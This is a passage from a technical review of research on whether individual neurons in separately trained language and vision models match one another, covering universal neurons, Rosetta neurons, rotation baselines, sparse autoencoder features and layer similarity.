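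The clusters that contain neurons from only one network may be more informative. Their between-net similarity is zero by definition, and Li and colleagues left them out of the plots for conv3 to conv5 by showing only the first 100 clusters. These layers had 130, 155 and 131 clusters in total. If all the omitted clusters came from a single network, such clusters made up 23 to 35 percent of each layer's total. A cluster of several similar neurons from one network would count against the hypothesis, at least for those neurons. But a single-network cluster could also be one isolated neuron or a loose collection of leftovers, and the paper does not give the sizes of these clusters.

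In conv2, one cluster for green objects had four neurons from Net1 and three from Net2, and another, for red and magenta objects, had three from each. These labels come from looking at the image patches that activate each neuron most, so neurons with the same label can differ in other ways. Still, the clusters suggest that a network often has several neurons for roughly the same feature, and that the number depends on the seed.

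The number of neurons in each group also affects where the nearest neighbour is. Within the cluster, a green-object neuron in Net1 has three possible partners in its own network and three in the other, while one in Net2 has two in its own and four in the other. If the similarities within the cluster were random, the nearest neighbour would be in the other network for half of the Net1 neurons and two thirds of the Net2 neurons, or 57 percent overall. A modest majority of nearest neighbours could therefore be in the other network even if neurons were no more alike across networks than within one.

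### What the existing matrices could add

A few lines of code would compute the missing half of $D$, since the notebook loads the within-model correlations of all four networks and the cross-model correlations of all six pairs, for every layer. Comparing each network with each of the three others gives twelve results per layer, enough to see whether the sign of $D$ depends on the seeds.

The same data would also provide the random-rotation baseline. If $Q$ is a random rotation of network B's standardised neurons, the correlation of neuron $i$ in A with the rotated neuron $j$ is

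$$r^{\text{rot}}_{ij}=\frac{(C_{AB}\,Q)_{ij}}{\sqrt{(Q^{\top}C_{BB}\,Q)_{jj}}}$$

which doesn't require running the networks again.

The fully connected layers would be worth adding, since Li and colleagues published no matches for them. Two of these layers have 4,096 neurons each, and AlexNet's standard training uses dropout there, which may produce more near-copies and lower $D$. The last layer has one neuron for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so each neuron's true counterpart is known and the layer could be used to check the method. The neuron for one breed of dog should be closer to the same breed's neuron in another network than to a similar breed's neuron in its own.

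On their code page, Li and colleagues say the trained models and correlations can be downloaded, but the notebook has only the words "to be added" where the link should be. Anyone who can't get the files would have to retrain the networks, which takes little compute by current standards.

### Later work

No published study appears to have done this calculation. Researchers who reused the method mostly repeated the cross-model half. For instance, *Agent Embeddings* (2018) applied it to small networks that balance a pole, and found that representations were more similar among networks that balanced it well than among those that balanced it badly.

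*ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* (Stoica, Bolya and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a pooled search. It describes a method for combining two networks into one, in which the neurons of a layer in both networks form a single pool. The algorithm repeatedly takes the two most correlated neurons left in the pool, whichever network they belong to, and averages them. A setting limits the share of pairs that may come from the same network.

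For ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, this limit did not affect the combined network's accuracy, so Stoica and colleagues inferred that the algorithm had paired neurons mostly across networks. For ResNet-20 networks with eight times the usual width, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, the best limit was above 80 percent, so within-model pairs were important. Allowing within-model pairs did not help CIFAR-100 networks less than four times the usual width.

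These results suggest that the answer depends on how much spare capacity a network has. They are indirect, because Stoica and colleagues inferred the kinds of pair from accuracy and did not report counts. The two networks had also learned different classes, which should make their neurons less alike. Cross-model pairs seem to have dominated on ImageNet despite this, which makes that result stronger evidence for the hypothesis. The CIFAR-100 result is weaker evidence against it, because two wide networks trained on the same classes might have had better cross-model matches.

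In *Vanishing Feature*, Qu and Horvath (2024) applied the method to two VGG16 networks trained on the same classes from different initial weights. Their comparison covered the accuracy of the combined network, not which neurons the algorithm had paired.

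## Neurons that recur across language and vision models

Since the 2015 image experiment, most researchers comparing single neurons across networks have counted how many neurons in one network have a good match in another. They have done this for translation systems, image models and language models of up to about 30 billion parameters. The counts are evidence about the cross-model term of the nearest-neighbour gap $D$, and some of these studies also contain clues about the within-model term.

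### Early searches

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea to translation. They trained 18 recurrent networks, the usual design before transformers, to read English sentences. Fifteen translated into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three simply reproduced the English. The three networks for each language learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences. For each of a network's 500 top-layer neurons, Bau and colleagues computed two scores:

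$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(i)=\max_{m}\max_j |r(a_i,b^m_j)|\qquad \mathrm{MinCorr}(i)=\min_{m}\max_j |r(a_i,b^m_j)|$$

Here $b^m_j$ is neuron $j$ of another network $m$. MaxCorr is the neuron's strongest correlation with any neuron in the 17 other networks. MinCorr is the lowest of its strongest correlations in each of those networks, so it is high only for neurons that recur in all of them.

Neurons with good matches were important. In an English–Spanish network, switching off the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered the BLEU score, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the 50 lowest-ranked.

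Bau and colleagues also tested how well single neurons detect text inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. They measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The best neuron in each of the 15 translation networks scored 0.60 on average, and the second-best scored 0.32. Most of the best detectors also had high MaxCorr ranks. So for this feature, a neuron's closest counterpart was probably in another network, as the hypothesis predicts. But this is only one feature, and in two of the networks the two best neurons scored almost the same.

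A neuron for verb tense in an English–Arabic network shows how much the task matters. Its best matches in the other two Arabic networks had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57, and its best match in a French network had −0.69. In the networks that only copied English, the strongest correlation was −0.33. The French neuron carries much the same information with the opposite sign, so searching for the highest positive correlation, as most later studies do, would have missed it.

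*Rosetta Neurons* extended the search to eight image models with different designs and purposes, including classifiers, image generators and models trained without labels. Using 1,600 generated images and a five-neighbour version of the mutual rule, it typically found about 50 shared concepts, such as the colour red or a dog's nose. It merged "synonym" neurons within the generator before counting, so the count leaves out the duplicates that matter for $D$. Some matches may reflect features that merely occur together. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, the matched neurons of two models both responded where the tongue would normally be.

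### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of language models that differ only in their random seed. They used five versions each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium and repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M. They compared the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, excluding line breaks and the markers at the start of each text.

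They took each neuron of one copy and searched all layers of the other four for its best match. They then subtracted a random-rotation baseline to get the neuron's excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j r(a_i,b^m_j)-\max_j r(a_i,\tilde b^m_j)\Big)$$

Each $\tilde b^m_j$ is a random mixture of the neurons in a layer of network $m$. Gurnee and colleagues made these mixtures by multiplying the layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers, which is approximately a rotation. If the layers of two networks held the same information but had no individual neurons in common, the mixtures should match neuron $i$ about as well as the real neurons do, and the excess would be near zero.

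A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. If its best matches in the four other networks average 0.80 and its baselines average 0.25, the excess is 0.55 and the neuron is universal. If its baselines averaged 0.35, the same matches would give an excess of only 0.45, and it would not qualify. A neuron with an average baseline of 0.5 or more cannot be universal, because no correlation exceeds 1.

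| Model | Neurons | Universal share | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |

(The count for GPT2-medium works out to 1.27 percent, slightly more than the percentage in the paper.)

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the share might fall as models grow, but left the question open. Size can't explain the difference between the first two rows, since GPT2-small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons. They differ in their training text and in how they represent positions, and the GPT-2 models, unlike Pythia, were trained with dropout.

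The strength of a neuron's best match depended little on which copy it was compared with. The difference between the highest and lowest best-match scores across copies averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for the universal ones. A single pair of networks should therefore give a fair estimate of the cross-model term of $D$, at least for networks trained on the same data.

The best matches also tended to be at a similar depth. Neurons that respond to the previous token, such as a comma, were most common in layers 4 to 6. Other universal neurons responded to negation, plurals, medical text, or places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

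In GPT2-medium, the weighted sum that enters the function $\sigma$ is usually negative and occasionally very high for universal neurons, whereas for most neurons it roughly follows a bell curve. Universal neurons are therefore silent most of the time and occasionally respond strongly, as one would expect of neurons that each detect a single specific feature. Neurons that fire on most tokens had low excess correlations.

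Gurnee and colleagues did not report the corresponding figure within a network, which is each neuron's highest activation correlation with another neuron in the same network. Their comparison of weights cannot replace it because it uses a different scale.

### How early universal neurons appear

Nandan and colleagues followed five copies of GPT2-small through training. They used 5 million tokens of text to measure the excess correlation after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, which are a quarter, a half and three quarters of the full run.

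| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.6 | At 0.5 | At 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Most of the universal neurons were already there at the first checkpoint. The threshold affects the universal share much more than the training step does. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share almost five times as large. An estimate such as "about 5 percent of neurons are universal" therefore depends heavily on a threshold that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge has no principled basis.

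At the same threshold, the shares are a little higher than the 4.16 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT2-small. One likely reason is that Nandan and colleagues tested each pair of networks separately instead of averaging over four comparisons. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 counts as universal in one of the four comparisons, but its average of 0.45 is below the threshold.

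More than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint, compared with about 6 percent expected if membership were random, so most of these neurons take on a role early in training and keep it. Persistence was above 90 percent in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5.

When Nandan and colleagues set the output of all universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially and its loss rose. The effect was largest for universal neurons in the first layer. They also report that switching off all the other neurons changed very little. This is hard to believe because the other neurons make up about 94 percent of MLP neurons, so the comparison needs repeating.

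Dravid and colleagues ran a better-controlled version on Pythia-160M. They switched off 2,672 neurons that had a match in GPT-2 and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers, using five different random selections. Removing the matched neurons damaged the model's predictions far more. Neither experiment can detect duplicates, because if a matched neuron has a near-copy in its own network, the copy may well be in the matched group too and be switched off with it.

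### Rosetta neurons in larger models

Dravid and colleagues then asked how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They used models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), ranging from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. They paired models of similar size from different families and compared each pair on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. They counted mutual nearest neighbours as shared, however low their correlation.

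Different model families split text into tokens differently, so their activations have to be aligned before they can be compared. Suppose one model splits "playing chess" into "play", "ing" and " chess", while another splits it into "playing", " ch" and "ess". Both have a boundary after "playing", which divides the text into two shared stretches. Dravid and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over the tokens in each stretch and correlated the averages.

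The number of shared neurons followed a power law,

$$|\mathcal R|=c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $c$ is a constant that depends on the families. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Larger models thus have more shared neurons, but these are a smaller share of the total, because the share is proportional to $x^{\alpha-1}$. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give $10^{0.6}\approx 4$ times as many shared ones, so the share falls to about 40 percent of its previous value. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.7 it falls to 32 and 50 percent. From 40,000 to 2 million neurons, an exponent of 0.6 would reduce the share to about a fifth.

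The fits were very close, with $R^2$ around 0.99, but some used few data points. For example, the curve for Pythia and GPT-2 covers only three model sizes. The models also differ in training data and design, not only in size.

Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing two seeds of a Pythia model at each of five sizes. Models of all sizes were trained on the same data and had processed the same number of tokens at each step.

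| Model | Neurons | Shared before training | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | At the end | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 194 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 704 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

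At the end of training, the exponent was 0.68. This is the best evidence that model size itself lowers the shared fraction, although the largest model tested is small by current standards.

The two largest models had many more shared neurons after 1,000 steps than at any later checkpoint. The exponent at that point was 1.11, so the share was still growing with model size. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' predictions, which became much more alike across seeds early in training and then diverged. The parallel is loose, since the number of shared neurons in Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M never fell in this way. Still, it means $D$ could also change during training, so an early measurement may not hold for the finished model.

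Pythia-160M shared 3,156 neurons with a version of itself trained from a different seed, and 2,672 with GPT-2, which also differs in training data and design. This drop of about 15 percent is surprisingly small.

For vision, Dravid and colleagues matched image generators with recognition models of up to 5 billion parameters by generating 50,000 images and running them through the recognition model. The exponents were again between about 0.5 and 0.7. To check whether using generated images distorts the result, they matched two recognition models on both real and generated images. Generated images gave about 93 percent as many shared neurons as real ones, and the two sets of shared neurons had a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.8. The recognition model DINOv3 was an exception, with no steady growth in shared neurons. Its training keeps some internal statistics close to their earlier values, and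 Dravid and colleagues suspect this changes how features are distributed over neurons.

### Checks against chance

Two tests show that the matches depend on what the networks have learned. In the first, untrained networks had few shared neurons, and the number did not grow systematically with size. In the second, Dravid and colleagues kept the trained models but shuffled the order of the activations in one of them. Each neuron kept the same set of activations, but these no longer lined up with the other model's activations on the same text. The number of shared neurons fell to between roughly 20 and 100 at every size, compared with thousands when the activations were correctly aligned.

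They also varied the amount of text from 1,000 to 100 million tokens for one pair of models with nearly 7 billion parameters each. The set of shared neurons became more stable with more text. When they relaxed the rule so that neurons only had to be among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours, they found more pairs but similar exponents.

### Selectivity and scale

Shared neurons became more selective in larger models, while the others did not. One measure is how strongly a neuron's effect on the output concentrates on a few tokens. If $c_k$ is the cosine between the neuron's output vector and the unembedding vector of token $k$, the excess kurtosis over $V$ tokens is

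$$\frac1V\sum_{k=1}^{V}\left(\frac{c_k-\bar c}{s}\right)^4-3$$

where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cosines. It is about 0 when the cosines follow a bell curve. For a neuron that promotes 50 of 50,000 tokens equally and leaves the rest alone, it is about 995. In Pythia, the average rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. OPT and Qwen2.5 had the same trend.

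For image models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether they had a single visual feature in common. The share of "yes" answers rose with model size for shared neurons and fell for the others. GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. When asked to predict which new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

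Larger language models also had more shared neurons for specialised text, especially code and mathematics. One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript from a collection of code in six programming languages with an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, which also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09, and random choice scored 0.06. This suggests that the shared neuron has no duplicate in its layer, but doesn't establish it. Dravid and colleagues chose the second neuron from the unmatched ones, and a true duplicate might have had its own match in the other model.

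Higher selectivity makes good cross-model matches more plausible, because a neuron that responds to one clear feature has little else that could differ between networks. Higher selectivity also fits Dravid and colleagues' analytical model. But several neurons in one network can be equally selective for the same feature, so the trend toward higher selectivity does not show that duplicates become rarer.

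### Weak mutual matches and the missing comparison

Two neurons can be mutual nearest neighbours without being similar. In Dravid and colleagues' analytical model, shared neurons have a correlation above 0.5, but the matching rule has no such minimum. Between Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds, 8.6 percent of neurons have a mutual nearest neighbour, while 1.26 percent meet Gurnee and colleagues' stricter criterion.

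Mutual matches can be much weaker still. If a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons were compared with a randomly rotated copy of itself, about half the neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour, at a correlation of only about 0.06. Neither of the two tests against chance covers this case, because untrained networks have learned nothing they could share and shuffling destroys all the shared information. The random-rotation baseline of Gurnee and colleagues does cover it, because a rotation preserves the information and removes only the shared neurons.

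Most of Dravid and colleagues' matches are probably not this weak. They selected neurons by their activations, but the selected neurons also differed from the rest in their effects on the vocabulary and in how much damage removing them caused. Random partners would not produce such differences. Still, we can't tell how many pairs are close from the number of pairs alone.

The mutual rule can also reject close matches. If two near-duplicates in A both resemble the same neuron in B, only one of them can be that neuron's nearest neighbour. The other counts as unmatched, even if its correlation with the neuron in B is above 0.8. Some of the decline in the shared fraction could therefore come from larger models having more duplicates, which would count against the hypothesis, and some from neurons with no counterpart anywhere.

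The invented neurons below show how the two labels relate to the gap. Each has a random-rotation baseline of 0.2, and its best cross-model correlation is the same in every other network. The second and third are near-duplicates.

| Neuron | Best cross-model correlation | Best within-model correlation | Universal? | Mutual nearest neighbour? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 0.85 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes | +0.55 |
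| First duplicate | 0.85 | 0.93 | Yes | Yes | −0.08 |
| Second duplicate | 0.83 | 0.93 | Yes | No | −0.10 |
| Weak mixture | 0.25 | 0.15 | No | Yes | +0.10 |
| Another weak mixture | 0.25 | 0.40 | No | No | −0.15 |

Universal neurons and mutual nearest neighbours can each have a positive or a negative gap, because neither label depends on the best within-model correlation, which a researcher would also need to measure.

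Universal neurons are also too few to determine the average. If each of the 1,253 in GPT2-medium had a gap of +0.5, together they would add about 0.006 to $D$, and an average gap of −0.0065 among the remaining 98.7 percent of neurons would cancel this out. Whether $D$ is positive therefore depends almost entirely on neurons with mediocre matches in other networks, whose best matches in their own network could be slightly better or slightly worse.

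## Shared neurons or only a shared space

A neuron can have a mediocre match in another network even if that network has learned exactly the same things. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, $a_1$ for French text and $a_2$ for legal text. Network B has the neurons

$$b_1=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad b_2=\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2}$$

If A's next layer uses the sum $3a_1+a_2$, B's next layer can compute the same number as $2\sqrt2\,b_1+\sqrt2\,b_2$. This works for every other weighted sum, so the two layers hold the same information. But B has no neuron for French text and none for legal text, and no neuron in A correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in B. The networks share a space, the set of all weighted sums of their neurons, but not the neurons themselves. The nearest-neighbour gap $D$ is still positive (+0.71), as it was for the rotated copy of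 four neurons.

The neurons of a layer are one possible basis for its space, meaning one set of directions for describing it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged if there is an incentive for features to line up with the basis directions. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, have no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. An MLP layer has one, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. In the example, $b_2$ is negative whenever $a_2$ is larger than $a_1$, so it couldn't be the output of a ReLU neuron, which is never negative. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that even with this incentive, features often fail to line up with neurons.

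*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) adds the property of convergence. A basis is convergent if separately trained networks arrive at the same one. A basis can be privileged without being convergent, as with the single on/off neuron that has several equally good ways to group its features.

### What happens when a layer is rotated

Khosla and Williams tested whether image networks converge on the same neurons or only on the same space. For this they developed the soft-matching distance. If $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the activation lists of the neurons in two layers, the distance is

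$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

where the weights $P_{ij}$ obey the same rules as in the soft-matching score. One can think of $P$ as the cheapest plan for moving goods from the warehouses of one company to those of another, with the squared distance between two warehouses as the cost of a shipment. For standardised neurons, $\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2=2-2r$, and the weights add up to 1. The distance is therefore $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the soft-matching score, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1.

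Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, the distance obeys the triangle inequality. If two networks are each 0.2 away from a third (a score of 0.98), they are at most 0.4 apart (a score of at least 0.92).

Khosla and Williams then drew a random rotation $Q$, applied the partial rotation $Q^{\alpha}$ to one layer for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and recomputed the score each time. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers of ResNet20 networks trained from different seeds. If the networks shared only a space, it would have stayed flat. The score also fell when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, which has a different design, and when the two networks had learned from different image collections.

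Kapoor and colleagues measured the size of this effect in four designs. The table shows how much higher the one-to-one matching score was for the original neurons than for rotated ones. Each range runs from the layer with the smallest difference to the layer with the largest.

| Network | Trained on CIFAR-100 | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6% to 51% | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | −3% to 35% | 3% to 181% |
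| VGG16 | 6% to 64% | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 2% to 35% | 42% to 90% |

In almost every layer, the original neurons score higher than rotated ones, so image networks share neurons to some degree. The difference is larger for ImageNet in all four designs, which suggests that the training data affect how far neurons converge. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet without labels, rotation lowered the average score by about 15 percent.

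Some layers also have very high scores after rotation. In ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, the highest rotated score was 0.83, the same as the highest original score. Random mixtures can score this high only if most of a layer's activity varies along very few directions. In such a layer, neurons within one network probably resemble one another too, so a high cross-model correlation is weak evidence about the sign of $D$.

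Kapoor and colleagues compared the one-to-one score with two more flexible ones. Procrustes alignment, which can rotate one layer to fit the other, gave higher scores in every network. Allowing any linear transformation raised the scores only slightly further. Individual neurons therefore account for some of the similarity between two seeds, but most of it is in the geometry of the space.

In vision transformers, by contrast, rotating the layers hardly changed the one-to-one score. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these models have no shared axes. However, they used the running vector at a special summary token, and no function like $\sigma$ acts on the entries of that vector one at a time. Their result fits McCann's finding that the running vectors of separately trained language models differ by large rotations, but it doesn't show whether the MLP neurons of vision transformers recur.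 Kapoor and colleagues also compared two seeds of Pythia-160M and found the same ranking of the three scores, but they reported no rotation test for language models.

Khosla, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher reported privileged axes both in brains and in the second-to-last layer of trained networks. Longon and colleagues point out that such axes need not be interpretable. Two networks could mix unrelated features in the same way, and their polysemantic neurons would then match.

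Matching individual neurons does not seem to help much in telling kinds of network apart. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models and tested how well each similarity measure separates families of models that share a design and training method. Their score, $d'$, is the average similarity within families minus the average across families, divided by the typical spread. Soft matching, which matches individual neurons, scored 3.59, and linear CKA, which ignores rotations, scored 3.91.

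### Matching groups of neurons

Between single neurons and whole layers there are small groups, which Li and colleagues had already looked for with sparse weighted sums. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, gave the idea an exact definition. A group $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in the other if weighted sums of $Y$'s neurons can reproduce every neuron in $X$ with a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$, and vice versa. For a neuron $x$ with the list of activations $z_x$, the condition is

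$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_x,\mathrm{span}(z_Y)\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert$$

A match is "simple" if it isn't a union of smaller matches. In the example with French and legal text, the two neurons of A and the two of B form a simple match, since no smaller groups match exactly. If B were a copy of A with its neurons reordered, there would be two simple matches, each containing one neuron from each network. The size of the simple matches therefore indicates whether two networks share neurons or only a space.

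Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each of several VGG and ResNet designs. To compare a layer across two networks, they started with all its neurons and repeatedly removed those that the other network's remaining neurons could not reproduce. Few neurons remained in most convolutional layers, and almost none did in deep networks. More remained near the input and output, but small simple matches were rare even there. In one layer near the output, typical simple matches contained around 100 neurons. They concluded that almost no single neuron, or small set of neurons, learns a similar representation in two networks.

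Wang and colleagues used a far stricter standard for a match than the rotation tests did, which could explain why the results seem to conflict. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, which they used for a layer near the input, two single neurons match only if the cosine between their activations is at least $\sqrt{1-0.3^2}\approx0.95$. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 would need $\varepsilon=0.6$. Each neuron the procedure removes also becomes unavailable for reproducing neurons in the other network, which can lead to further removals. The result is good evidence against near-exact copies in those networks but weak evidence about $D$, which can be positive even if the best cross-model correlation is only 0.5. Wang and colleagues themselves said their measure might be a poor one.

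### Separating mixed features before matching

If two networks mix the same features differently, separating the features first should reveal the similarity. Longon and colleagues tried this with a sparse autoencoder for each network, starting with the small 64-feature networks described earlier. With 16 or 32 neurons, the soft-matching score between two seeds was much higher for autoencoder features than for neurons, and with 32 it was close to 1. With 8 neurons it was lower, perhaps because the two seeds had few features in common. They also used randomly initialised autoencoders to check that a longer and sparser list of numbers doesn't raise the score by itself.

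The results for full-size image networks were mixed. In ResNet50, autoencoder features matched better than neurons in a deep layer but worse in a middle layer. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, they matched better in both layers, and the gain was larger in the deeper one. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers have more complex and sparser features, which favours superposition, while in the middle of ResNet50 the autoencoder's errors outweigh the benefit.

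In their transformer experiment, Longon and colleagues used the output of the MLP layer, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed its neurons, so what they call neurons are coordinates of the running vector. Part of the gain could come from replacing arbitrary coordinates with autoencoder features. They also acknowledge that an autoencoder might construct new representations instead of recovering the network's own. When they predicted one network from the other by linear regression, using autoencoder features for both networks usually lowered the score.

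### Learned features depend on the seed too

Bricken and colleagues found that autoencoder features matched across two small language models better than neurons did. This supports using features to compare networks, but training an autoencoder also starts from a random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) measured how much that seed matters by training pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order.

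Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of 32,768 features were shared for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and 30 percent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour instead hardly changed the shared fraction.

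Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in a given autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other autoencoder was 0.10.

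The shared fraction fell when the autoencoder had more features or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Earlier studies had found more than 90 percent of features shared for GPT-2, but they used smaller autoencoders of a different type, which Paulo and Belrose confirmed is more stable.

An unmatched feature in a comparison across models could therefore reflect a difference between the models or only a difference between the autoencoders. If someone compared Llama 3 8B with an exact copy of itself by training a new autoencoder on each, only about 30 percent of the features would count as shared, even though every neuron would have a perfect match. The 42 percent for Pythia-160M is also not comparable with the 1.26 percent of universal neurons in the same model, because the 42 percent comes from a single network and uses a different measure and threshold.

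### Comparing whole layers

Researchers have compared layers at different positions in one network as well as layers at the same position in different networks. Kornblith and colleagues used such comparisons to test similarity measures. For a given layer of one network, the most similar layer in a network trained from a different seed should be the one at the same position. Earlier evidence for this correspondence came mainly from measures that ignore rotations and other linear changes. Kapoor and colleagues also found it with Procrustes alignment and soft matching, including between image networks of different designs.

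Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, looked for the same pattern in 24 open language models from five companies, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the running vector at the last token after every layer. For each text, they then found the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. The neighbours here are texts, not neurons. If $U_f(x)$ and $U_g(x)$ are the ten neighbours of text $x$ according to two layers $f$ and $g$, the similarity of the layers is the average overlap:

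$$M(f,g)=\frac{1}{10\times 2048}\sum_{x}\big|U_f(x)\cap U_g(x)\big|$$

Their main example is a text about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the text's ten neighbours, while two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 on average. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. For this text, each Llama layer was more similar to a layer in another company's model than to the other Llama layer.

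For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths were more similar on average than layers at different relative depths. A statistical test that allowed for the dependence between nearby layers gave a p-value below 0.005 for each pair. The match is between relative depths because the models have different numbers of layers. For instance, Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Their early layers line up almost one to one, but many of the middle layers in Llama-3.1-70B correspond to only a few in Mistral-7B.

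The test doesn't establish that the hypothesis is true for layers, because it compares cross-model pairs at similar depths with cross-model pairs at different depths. The nearest-neighbour version would compare a layer's best match in another model with its best match in its own, which is probably the layer just before or after it, since each layer only adds to the running vector. A layer's closest match could therefore usually be in its own network, even though distant layers of that network are very different.

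### Attention heads

Attention heads are closer to neurons, since a layer has several of them side by side. A head sets how much each token draws on each earlier token, and these amounts form a square table for each text. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared these tables across seeds. They trained 24 small designs with two, four or eight layers 50 times each, and two versions of GPT2-small five times each. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, measuring similarity by the average cosine over 100 prompts. A head's stability is its average similarity to these best matches.

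In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Stability dipped more in the middle layers of deeper models. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that uses weight decay, made heads more stable in the deeper models and hardly changed how well those models predicted text. $D$ might therefore also depend on the optimiser.

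Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same layer of one network. Heads were least similar to one another in the middle layers and more alike in early and late layers. Similarity across networks follows the same pattern, much as the universal neurons in GPT-2 often had near-duplicates. But the within-network figure is an average over all heads in the layer, while the cross-network figure is a best match, so subtracting one from the other would favour the hypothesis. A fair comparison would use the best match for both figures, as $D$ does for neurons. Anyone could make this comparison, because Bali and colleagues published the weights of all their models.

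The cosine has a high floor for short prompts, which would affect both sides of this comparison. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the table is the same for every head. Suppose two heads each put all their attention on a single token in each row, and that token differs between the heads in every row after the first. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine is $1/n$, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for 50. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found lower stability for longer prompts.

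Stability may also relate to importance differently in neurons and heads. In translation systems and small language models, neurons with good matches in other networks mattered more than the rest. For heads in later layers, Bali and colleagues found that removing unstable ones tended to do more damage than removing stable ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

### Why layers are a poor guide to neurons

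A layer's position largely determines what it does. The first layer receives little more than the tokens, the last has to prepare the prediction, and each layer in between works on what the earlier ones have produced. Swapping layers 5 and 20 would normally ruin a network. Two networks of the same design have the same sequence of positions, which helps explain why their fifth layers are more alike than the fifth and twentieth layers of either one.

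Two neurons in the same layer have no such difference in position. They read from and add to the same running vector, and swapping them doesn't change the output. The design allows them to do the same job, and only training can give them different ones. To measure how far training does this, we have to compare individual neurons, because comparing layers can't show it.

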